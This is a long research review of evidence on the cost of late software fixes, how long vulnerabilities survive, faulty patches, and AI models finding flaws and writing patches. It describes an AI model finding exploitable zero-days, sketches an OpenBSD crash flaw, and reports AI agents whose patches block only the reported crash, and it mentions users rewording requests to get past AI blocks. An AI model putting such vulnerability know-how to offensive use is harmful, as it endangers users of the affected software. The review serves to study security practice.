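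Daniel Berry tried to find this study and describes the search in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*. He found many mentions of it, all with the same data. Those that gave a source cited a paper that also lacked a full reference and whose authors did not work at IBM. The numbers also matched a table in Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, which Pressman had credited to course notes from 1981.

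Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about folklore in software engineering, also looked for the source of the numbers. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), an issue of a programming newsletter, recounts his finding that the institute was an internal training programme, not a research body. The newsletter concludes that the numbers are, as far as anybody knows, made up. That goes a little too far, since the lecturer may have had real projects in mind, but nobody can say which projects or what anyone measured.

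Bad numbers of this kind spread easily. Menzies and colleagues checked nine sets of cost ratios listed in a NASA table as the results of studies, and found that only Boehm's came from real project data. Four were invented examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one was extrapolated from defect counts in a single project, and two gave no traceable data. Despite his careful work on the IBM ratios, Berry uses the median of those nine sets in his lectures and tells students that a requirements error costs ten times as much to correct during programming.

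### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on newer data, from 171 commercial projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The projects, most of them in the United States and Mexico, included shopping sites, banking systems and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes, inspect one another's work, and time themselves with a stopwatch tool. For each defect, they recorded the phases in which it was introduced and removed.

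The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing all the working time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed. For example, if three people spend half an hour reviewing a design and deal with six defects, they use 90 minutes of work, or 15 minutes per defect. The developers had also estimated the time for each repair, but those estimates left out meetings and running tests. The broader measure can overstate the time that late defects take, because half the time of a long test counts toward each defect if the test finds only two.

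The table gives the median minutes per defect. Integration testing combines code from different people, system testing tries out the whole program, and acceptance testing involves its users.

| Where the defect began | First review | Integration testing | System testing | Acceptance testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

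Repair times rose far less than in one widely copied version of Boehm's curve, which shows a fortyfold rise between requirements and acceptance testing. That would have taken the requirements row from 13 minutes to more than eight hours. Almost none of the differences passed the researchers' statistical test. The exception was mistakes from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile (the time that only one repair in ten exceeded) rose threefold, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing.

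This does not prove that fixing defects late takes no extra time. Requirements defects took roughly twice as long to fix in late testing as in the first review. The researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance, partly because the times varied so much. In system testing, the median repair took 24 minutes, but the middle half of repair times spanned 108 minutes.

The sample was also narrow. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. The researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and around a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process. The four researchers make no claim about projects that do not use it.

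The study's most serious limit for our question is that its data stop before delivery, so it does not measure the cost of any fix made after release.

Menzies and colleagues reply that the older reports showed costs rising well before delivery, by as much as a hundredfold. They argue that if that early rise is missing, we should not trust the rest of the curve. This is a fair argument against the curve, but it does not establish what happens at release, because a fix made after the first release requires work that the same fix would not have required a week before it. Sistany (2026) lists some of this work in *After Cheap Discovery*. The maker has to rewrite the fix for each older version it still supports, schedule a new release and bring customers through the upgrade.

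So the cost of a fix is likely to jump at release, even where it doesn't jump in earlier phases. The size of that jump is unknown, and Sistany knows of no published breakdown of what each part of a repair costs.

### Larger systems

Some organisations do report very large ratios. Menzies and colleagues mention a series of workshops at which participants from Toshiba and IBM compared fixes made early in a large project with fixes made after delivery. The participants put the ratios at 1:137 and 1:117, but neither company supplied its data.

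In the NASA study *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Jonette Stecklein and colleagues set the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. The cost rose to between 21 and 78 units in integration and testing, and to between 29 and more than 1,500 in operation. But their cases included a military aircraft and a communications satellite, so part of the increase is the cost of changing hardware, which a software patch avoids.

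In 1982, J. Page presented an analysis of data from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory that showed a smaller increase. The average effort to correct an error often about doubled between coding and system testing and again by acceptance testing, rising about fourfold before delivery. Menzies and colleagues also cite figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center for certain non-critical defects, which took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The ratios from NASA alone therefore range from 1.25 to more than 1,500.

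More recent findings still differ. Berry's table includes two later studies, Langenfeld (2016) and Hamill (2017), in which a requirements error costs about 7 and 24 times as much to fix, respectively, by the last phase covered. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog post with its own analysis of repair times, reports a general upward trend, but also many fixes that took less than five minutes. It calls the very large ratios discredited folklore. In one safety-critical project, Shape of Code found that later repairs took only slightly longer and that who did the repair mattered more.

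All these studies compare early fixes of some flaws with late fixes of others, because nobody fixes the same flaw twice. A flaw that survives three rounds of review is probably harder to find and understand than one spotted on the first day, and it might have cost more to fix at any point. A rising cost curve can therefore exaggerate how much the delay itself adds.

The safest conclusion is that late fixes usually cost somewhat more. On small projects, the increase before release is modest. On large projects, it is sometimes very big, but the biggest ratios come from sources that others can't check or from systems that include hardware. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that late fixes cost 100 times as much.

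### Total spending and the backlog

A 1978 survey of 487 business computing departments is one of the better historical sources on total spending. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reports that maintenance took 49% of their software effort, against 43% for developing new programs. Only 21.7% of the maintenance effort was repair, which is about a tenth of all software effort. The largest share of maintenance went into updates. Shape of Code calls the claim that maintaining a program generally costs more than writing it folklore.

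Recent studies mostly count unfixed flaws and include little data on money. In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% of them worried about the extra maintenance that a high volume of updates brings, while 44% felt prepared for it. Asked why fixes wait, 28% chose the risk of breaking something and 22% chose lack of time. The chief executive of ActiveState, which co-sponsored the survey, wrote this account of it.

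Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) found from scans of 1.6 million applications that 82% of organisations had flaws that had stayed open for more than a year, up from 74% in 2025. The backlog grew even though the rate of flaws fell slightly, because organisations found more of their flaws without fixing many more. The data came from Veracode, which sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

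*Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), a study of the Linux company Red Hat covering 2016 to 2024, found hints that the growing backlog might be slowly stabilising. Its statistics did not account for the size and complexity of Red Hat's product range, so a rise in patching could mean that the software got worse or just that there was more of it.

Figures that Sistany takes from Verizon and from Qualys, a security company, show that the total work of fixing vulnerabilities can grow even when each fix takes no longer. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of instances that organisations had to deal with of vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers rose from 296 million to 527 million. The median time to fix the instances that teams did close stayed at nine days, but the share of these vulnerabilities that organisations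 fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The 2026 surge in reported flaws has presumably increased the workload further.

AI could shorten the delay in patching by making patches easier to write. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in some test collections. A plausible patch stops the known attack and passes the existing tests. The survey answers suggest this will help less than one might hope, because teams that hesitate to install a patch for fear of breaking something already have one.

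### Costs that fall on users

Developers' records also leave out most of the work a late fix creates for everyone else. If a programmer spends two hours on a patch and 10,000 organisations each spend an hour testing and installing it, the developer's records show the two hours but not the other 10,000. The same repair before release would have taken users no time, so a late fix can take far more total work than an early one, even if the programmer spends the same time on both.

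The best-known attempt to count such costs is a 2002 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which estimated that inadequate software testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year. The researchers surveyed software developers and users in transport manufacturing and financial services, then scaled up the results to the whole economy. Users bore more than half of the cost, in avoiding errors or dealing with their consequences. The researchers thought that feasible improvements in testing could save about $22 billion a year.

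The $59.5 billion estimate covered software errors of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with attackers, and included developers' extra work before release. People sometimes wrongly quote it as the cost of insecure software or of patching. The estimate also does not measure whether repair costs have risen since.

Using a cost model based on 161 projects, Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than undependable software but is cheaper to maintain. If maintenance takes 70% of the lifetime budget, the two cost about the same overall. A maker that considered only its own budget would then have no strong reason to choose either, so users' costs can decide which is the better choice.

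They then added the losses that defects cause in operation, such as wasted working time and lost sales. Their example was a commercial billing system, and they assumed these losses would roughly equal the cost of building and maintaining it. The undependable version then cost about three times as much to own as the dependable one. These figures come from a model and the factor of three is rough, but it is easy to believe that the undependable version costs more.

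### Design flaws and coding slips

A coding slip is a mistake in carrying out a plan, while a design flaw is a mistake in the plan itself. A design flaw can be expected to become more expensive to fix over time, because people build on it and then have to redo that work. McConnell (2001) explains in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

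The direct evidence for this is weaker than the argument. In a million-line missile defence system that Menzies and colleagues cite, changes to the design took about twice as much effort as changes to the code or tests. The project's managers had worked hard to remove architectural risks early. In the 171 newer projects, the median time to fix a design defect rose by 18% between the first review and system testing, compared with 30% for a coding defect. But when six people write a program in two months, they have little time to build on a bad design.

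Menzies and colleagues accept that large systems may be different. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, where bad early decisions about the ship's basic design may be too expensive to reverse. The software for its lifts and radar displays can still change often, provided the connections between the parts are well defined.

Other evidence concerns which flaws take the longest to fix, regardless of when people find them. The newsletter Computer Things describes an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the slowest repairs, taking six days or more, involved problems such as features interfering with each other and poor performance across the whole system. These problems are easier to catch in a design than in finished code. Computer Things draws only a tentative conclusion from this and warns that such inferences are "30% research and 70% opinion".

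Boehm and Basili estimate that about 20% of defects cause 80% of the avoidable rework. If so, the average defect in that group causes sixteen times as much avoidable rework as the average defect outside it. The break-even formula uses the average cost of a late repair, whereas the median time in the 171 projects describes a typical defect. A few very expensive flaws could raise the average a great deal without affecting the median.

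Boehm and Basili name designing only for normal conditions as one of the two main sources of this rework. When developers later have to accommodate abnormal conditions, they break the architecture, the design and the code. Attacks are abnormal conditions, so security falls into this category. The Anderson panel had made much the same complaint about the systems of 1972.

Flaws that take a lot of work to fix also tend to stay in the backlog. Sistany argues that teams clear the easy fixes first, so the flaws that remain are increasingly architectural. His example is a misplaced trust boundary between two services, where everything that relies on the boundary inherits the mistake. He infers this pattern from how teams set priorities and has not measured it. The work needed to fix a flaw is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sistany notes that a memory error in code that reads untrusted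 files is usually easy to fix, yet attackers will pay a lot for it.

Memory errors are also hard to classify as either slips or design flaws. Each one is a coding slip that a programmer can often correct in a few lines. But choosing a language that permits such errors is a design decision, and reversing it takes more work with each new line of code, even if the individual errors stay easy to fix.

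## Studies of how long flaws stay in released software

The cost of each repair matters less if there are eventually no flaws left to fix. A released version of a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities, so each fix should leave one fewer for attackers, as long as the patch adds no new ones. If the number falls fast enough, fixing flaws after release eventually makes an old program safe. Several researchers have tested this, mostly by counting the flaws people find in the same code each year.

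### Rescorla's doubt

Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, started with the choice facing a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers break into the machines whose owners are slow to install it. Call the cost of those break-ins *P*. If she keeps quiet and nobody finds the flaw again, it costs nothing. But if an attacker finds it, there is first a period of secret attacks, costing *S*, and then the same public round once the maker learns of the flaw. With a chance *r* that an attacker rediscovers it, reporting reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

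*r*(*S* + *P*) > *P*

Suppose the public round of attacks does 100 units of harm and the secret attacks would add 25. Reporting then helps only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

The chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw depends on how many flaws the software contains. If a program has 100 flaws and people will only ever find ten of them, in random order, that chance is at most 10%. A falling rate of discovery would suggest that the supply of flaws is limited and running down, whereas a constant rate would suggest that the supply is so large that years of searching have hardly reduced it. In that case, rediscovery is rare and reporting flaws mostly helps attackers.

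Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to test whether the rate at which flaws are found falls over time. He found no reliable decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0, although the first two had been in use for more than six years. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The rate fell no faster for severe flaws than for minor ones.

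Pooling all the data gave a more hopeful result, with half the flaws found in about two and a half years. Rescorla thought this figure exaggerated the decline, because there had not been time to find the older flaws in programs released late in the period. Even if he accepted the figure, reporting flaws was not clearly worthwhile. Economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today, so delaying the attacks has some value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting was worthwhile only if the secret attacks would add at least 12% to the total cost. He doubted that they would, since secrets of this kind tend to leak within about a month.

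He concluded that so much effort to find flaws ought to produce a visible effect, and that some of it might be better spent on faster patching and on recovering from attacks. He did not claim to have proved that looking for flaws is useless. His conclusion also did not apply to research into new classes of flaw or automatic ways of finding them.

### The reply from OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, replied with more precise data on a single system. Rescorla's index often listed only the recent versions that a flaw affected, which made old flaws look young. Ozment and Schechter instead went through the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. (They also describe Rescorla as having found a decline in one system, Red Hat Linux 6.2, though with other possible explanations.)

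The study examined OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no decline, systems developed with less care presumably wouldn't either. A decline there would show what is possible under good conditions, but would be weak evidence about the average program.

The study ran for seven and a half years, from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, of which 87 had been in the code from the start. OpenBSD publishes a new version about every six months, which divides the study into 15 periods. The developers removed 55 of the original flaws in the first seven periods, with between 4 and 12 in each, and 32 in the last eight, with between 1 and 8 in each. The average fell from 7.9 per period to 4.0.

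The fall in reports was uneven but too large to attribute to chance. When Ozment and Schechter divided the study period into equal halves, they counted 58 reports in the first and 28 in the second (this count omits one flaw), and the margins of error did not overlap. They also fitted seven statistical models, one of which matched the data acceptably. According to that model, people were finding an original flaw about every 20 days at the start of the study and every 42 days at the end, by which time they had found 67.6% of them. This implies about 129 original flaws in total, with 42 still undiscovered.

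So the supply of flaws runs down, at least in this case, which weakens Rescorla's argument but doesn't quite refute it. If people find two-thirds of the flaws in seven and a half years, the chance of rediscovery in that time is at most about two-thirds, short of the 80% needed in the example above.

The other 53 vulnerabilities came in with later versions, so the developers were adding new flaws while they fixed old ones. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, and any flaw still hidden in those lines was therefore still on users' machines.

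### Why measured lifetimes are too short

Half of the 87 original flaws were gone within 961 days, or 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter call this a lower bound on the median lifetime because they could include only flaws that someone had found, which leaves out the ones that last longest.

The study's figures show how much undiscovered flaws can affect the median lifetime. The median of the 87 known flaws is the 44th that developers removed. If the model was right that another 42 were undiscovered, the median of all 129 is the 65th, which developers removed in the ninth period, more than four years after the start. If 100 were undiscovered, the median would be the 94th of 187. Only 87 had been found, so the median lifetime would be longer than the study.

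Every study of this kind has the same problem. A longer study reduces it but can't remove it, because nobody knows how many flaws are left.

Another difficulty is that the number of discoveries depends on how hard people look. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and searchers find a tenth of the remaining flaws each year. They find ten in the first year and nine in the second. If twice as many people search in the second year, they find about 17, so the count rises even though fewer flaws remain. If half of the searchers stop instead, the rest find about five. The count then halves, much as it did in OpenBSD, even though 90 of the 100 flaws remained at the start of that year.

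Neither study could correct for this, since vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how well. The supply of flaws could therefore have been shrinking even though Rescorla's counts stayed flat, and OpenBSD's count could have fallen partly because people lost interest in searching. Ozment and Schechter also mention that when an outside supplier fixed several secret flaws in one update, they had to count the update as a single flaw, which may have made the supply look closer to exhaustion than it was.

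### Longer and wider studies

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years. They collected 263 vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020, 114 of them found since the earlier study. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release. They concluded that OpenBSD was becoming more secure, and that the Firefox web browser was too, based on nine years of data. But newly written code showed no steady improvement in either, so the gain came from repairing old code rather than from developers making fewer mistakes.

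However, the density falls partly because some flaws in recent releases have not been found yet. A flaw counts against every release that contained it, but only once it is found. One that entered the code in 2015 and is found in 2032 would not yet count against any release, so recent releases will look cleaner than old ones even if they are not. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases, but a tenth of their OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 7.3 years, so the effect probably reaches further back.

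Shi and colleagues report a median lifetime of 477 days for flaws in OpenBSD, about half of Ozment and Schechter's figure. The two teams dated flaws differently, so this does not mean that people had begun to find them twice as fast. When there was doubt, Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date. Shi and colleagues' main method uses the date of the newest line that a patch changed. In one case, the patch deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines were from 2017 and one was from a release about eight and a half years older, so the method dates that flaw to 2017.

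The broadest study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), estimated lifetimes for more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, using each project's record of who changed which line and when. It checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose true starting dates were already known. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average estimate was only 117 days too long.

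The average lifetime over all the vulnerabilities was about four years. It varied a great deal between projects, as this selection shows.

| Project | What it does | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | video processing | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
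| OpenSSL | encryption | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | network monitoring | 8.7 | 8.9 |

A short average can reflect frequent rewriting rather than good security, because a project that often rewrites its code has little old code and so few old flaws. These figures measure the time from when a flaw entered the code to when it was repaired. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a median "lifetime" of 34 days, but it counts from about when a flaw becomes public, so the two results do not conflict.

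Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the flaws people fix are getting older, by about 43 days each year. They interpreted this as a result of aging code, with developers introducing new flaws as fast as ever. If developers were instead introducing fewer flaws, those left to find would be mostly old, and the shrinking share of young flaws among the repairs should have changed the shape of the age distribution. The whole distribution stretched but kept its shape.

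Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flaws people fixed were younger than the surrounding code, and that this gap was growing in some projects, including Chromium. This is encouraging, because it may mean that the oldest parts of those programs have few flaws left. Another possible explanation is that people search old code less, although the team thought searchers were unlikely to treat old code and even older code very differently.

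Better tools had less visible effect on how long flaws lasted than researchers expected. Fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, came into wide use on open-source software around 2016 and is especially good at exposing memory errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to expose a batch of very old memory errors in Linux and then to catch new ones early, so that the lifetimes of the errors found would rise briefly and then fall. They saw no such pattern, and memory errors followed the same trend as other flaws.

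One reason may be that fuzzing catches many bugs so early that they never enter the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Another is that a fuzzer finds bugs only in the code its operators set it up to reach. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team later found more in versions of Linux that others had already fuzzed extensively.

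### The quiet period after a release

People tend to find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, as August and Niculescu assume in their model. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that vulnerabilities don't follow this pattern. The study recorded when people disclosed the first few exploitable flaws in each of 700 releases of 38 popular programs.

The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, this wait was longer than the wait between the first and second flaws, and in the median release it was about 1.5 times as long. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect.

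Of the first flaws found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions of the same program, where people had overlooked them, sometimes for years. The first flaw found is therefore not necessarily an easy one to find. Clark and colleagues think that the delay before it is found depends less on the quality of the code than on how well attackers know it. The wait for the first flaw, relative to the wait for the second, was almost twice as long when the first flaw was in new code, because attackers had to learn that code from the beginning but already knew the reused code.

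The effect is modest. If people found flaws at a constant random rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, compared with the 62% observed. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the release came out, and including them shortens the typical first wait to the same length as the second.

Even so, discoveries were not fastest at the start, contrary to the usual expectation. A maker who hears of no vulnerabilities in the first three months after release has learned very little about how many there are.

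### What AI search found in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

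One of them was in OpenBSD. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, trace it to code that the developers added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins. The flaw was 27 years old and had been present through nearly all of the period that Shi and colleagues covered, but neither study could count it.

The code handles ordinary internet connections. A computer sending data keeps a list of the gaps in what the receiver has confirmed. OpenBSD did not check where a confirmed range began, so an attacker could supply a starting number so large that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around and treated it as both very low and very high. The program then deleted the only gap on its list while trying to attach a new gap to it, which crashed the machine. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD computer could crash it repeatedly.

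Carlini and colleagues told the model little more than to find a vulnerability. They ran it on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, whose flaws had the second-shortest average lifetime among the 11 projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

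We can read these discoveries as evidence against relying on fixes after release. OpenBSD was the best case, with careful developers, public code and a measured decline in discoveries, yet a serious flaw survived there for 27 years. The several dozen other findings suggest that more flaws survived too. People had found an average of about 12 OpenBSD vulnerabilities a year, so if even 24 of those findings are real vulnerabilities, one search matched two years of human discoveries. On this reading, discoveries had declined because people were running out of flaws *they* could find, and a better searcher then found flaws of a kind that people had rarely found.

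There are some reasons not to read too much into the OpenBSD flaw. It lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and it was the most critical flaw found in the thousand runs. In FreeBSD, a related system whose developers are less known for caution, the same model wrote an exploit that gave a stranger complete control.

An old flaw can survive even after someone has found it. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* traces the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw to code that MIT also used and repaired in 2007. FreeBSD imported the unrepaired version a year later. The post is openly hostile to Anthropic, and its claim that Mythos simply remembered MIT's repair is speculation. But if its account of the code's history is right, people fixed this flaw long ago and the repair never reached every copy.

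Searching for flaws has become cheap. If $20,000 buys several dozen findings in one of the most carefully written operating systems, makers can afford to find and fix many more existing flaws than before, and to check new code before they ship it. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult transition, but they expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they eventually did from fuzzing, which people had also feared would help attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, although it also reported evidence that fixing flaws lags behind finding them. When it published its figures, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's discoveries.

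Cheap search also changes Rescorla's calculation. He doubted the value of finding flaws because an attacker was unlikely to find the same ones. Suppose that each run of a model like this has a one in a thousand chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw. An attacker who pays for a thousand runs has a 63% chance of finding it. With two such attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is 86%, which is above the 80% threshold in the earlier example. The one in a thousand figure is a guess based on a single success. But as more attackers get capable models, it becomes harder to argue for leaving a hidden flaw alone, however many other flaws the software has.

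The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how many flaws earlier searchers missed and the other how fast new searchers can find them. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, but there may be many, since each new fuzzing technique found flaws in code that people thought they had already searched. Fixing flaws reduces the total only if developers add them more slowly than others remove them, as Android's developers have managed for memory errors. A direct test of how many remain would be to repair everything that one model finds in a program and then search the same code with a stronger model. If the second search finds as many serious flaws as the first, the supply is far from running out.

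## Studies of faulty patches, slow installation and attacks

Finding a flaw protects people only if someone writes a patch that works and those who run the software install it, preferably before attackers reach them. Researchers have measured what goes wrong at each of these steps.

### How often a patch fails

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for an ordinary bug fix, and 59% of the security fixes changed only one function.

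Because these projects keep a public record of every change, Li and Paxson could search for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the same vulnerability or the earlier fix. For 440 vulnerabilities, developers had made such a change more than a day after the first fix. Li and Paxson examined a random sample of 50 of these by hand. In 26 cases the first fix had fixed the vulnerability only partly, and in 17 it had introduced a new error (four had both problems). In the remaining 11, developers had only added things like tests and documentation.

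If those proportions hold for all 440, about 7% of the vulnerabilities had an incomplete first fix and about 5% had a harmful one. The sample was only 50, so the true figure for incomplete fixes could easily be anywhere from 5% to 9%. Both figures are probably too low, because the search missed any second fix that did not mention the first, and no search could find a faulty patch that nobody had noticed yet.

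The incomplete fixes stayed incomplete for a median of 181.5 days, during which users who had installed the patch had no reason to think they were still exposed. Developers corrected the harmful fixes sooner, after a median of 33 days, probably because users complain when a patch breaks their program but don't notice when it leaves a vulnerability open.

### Blocking one attack without removing its cause

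Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, studied the ones that attackers were caught using. Stone (2022), a member of the team, reported that at least 9 of the 18 detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that the makers had already patched. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

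Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct and comprehensive. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the flaw, and a comprehensive one covers every place where the same mistake occurs. Software makers often block only the route that the sample attack took. One iPhone flaw let an attacker supply a size that made a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The patch rejected sizes that were too large but not ones that were too small, and attackers exploited a variant of the flaw.

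Developers can also undo a complete patch later. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in the Safari browser that developers had fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were found exploiting it in 2022.

Variants made up 25% of the zero-days in 2020 and 41% in 2022. Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at recognising variants, so the rise does not necessarily mean that patches got worse. These figures cover only the small number of flaws that attackers chose to use, whereas Li and Paxson's 7% describes patches in general, so 41% is not the share of patches that fail. The figures can both be true if attackers look for weak patches, which would make sense because they can learn from a patch where the maker's mistake was. AI companies have the same trouble when they block a request and users reword it.

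Google acknowledges that makers sometimes have to choose between protecting users quickly and fixing the problem thoroughly. A narrow patch that stops the current attack may well be the right first step, but it becomes a problem when the maker treats it as the complete fix.

### Patches written by AI

AI models can now write patches in minutes, so the difference between stopping an attack and removing its cause matters more than it used to. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list for the virtual machine to read. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes passed 15 values without packing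 them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have touched.

mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent given the same flaw instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point where the program had crashed, to make sure the value was a list. That stopped the reported crash. But other parts of the virtual machine read their values in the same way and could still crash. And if the first value happened to be a real list, the check passed and the program silently worked with the wrong data.

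Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws from 32 projects. Each agent received the program and one input that crashed it. The researchers then ran the patched program on that input, on related inputs that exploited the same flaw, and on harmless inputs whose results should not have changed. These are the results for four of the agents.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original attack | Also stopped related attacks | Fully solved |
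|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two OpenHands rows use the same tool with an older and a newer model. The newer model fully solved many more tasks, but checking only the original attack would have shown almost no difference between them.

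Shen and colleagues deliberately made the tasks hard by choosing flaws whose cause lay away from the place where the program crashed. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent could not just recall the published fix. Recall was a reasonable concern, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older set of tasks closely matched the developers' own. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents, and allowing up to five times as much spending barely helped.

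The security company 1Password ran a similar test, described in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The team picked six flaws that needed changes in several places, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that they chose flaws less than two months old to avoid memorised answers. Two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 patches per flaw under varying instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the cause. The team discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

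Only 26.0% of those patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected more than 67% to be clean. Even when the models had correct guidance, only 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when they had incorrect guidance.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For example, one of the six flaws let a user's text reach a component that could run it as code. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often filtered suspicious characters out of the text instead. By 1Password's count, 17% of all the patches fixed the flaw robustly.

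The exact percentages may be unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a very hostile blog post, lists several weaknesses that the researchers had reported in their own paper. The two models graded the patches, and their grades matched human reviewers' grades only 65.9% of the time. The official Linux fix, which the graders used as the right answer, contained a small error. The models reproduced that error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. The post also gives the success rate with correct guidance as 65.0%, but 1Password's page, which the company updated in October, gives 31%. The two figures may measure different things.

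The grading mistakes the post documents mostly made the AI patches look better than they were, so they give no reason to think the models did well. A better objection is that the study had no human comparison. Its 54% failure rate can't be compared directly with Li and Paxson's 7%, because Li and Paxson counted patches that a project had accepted, for flaws of every kind, while 1Password counted unreviewed drafts for six difficult flaws. People's first drafts may fail often too. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers' own first fix was defective in both projects where anyone could check.

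The models in these tests are also no longer the best available. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted that 1Password had not tested Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still failed about four tasks in ten.

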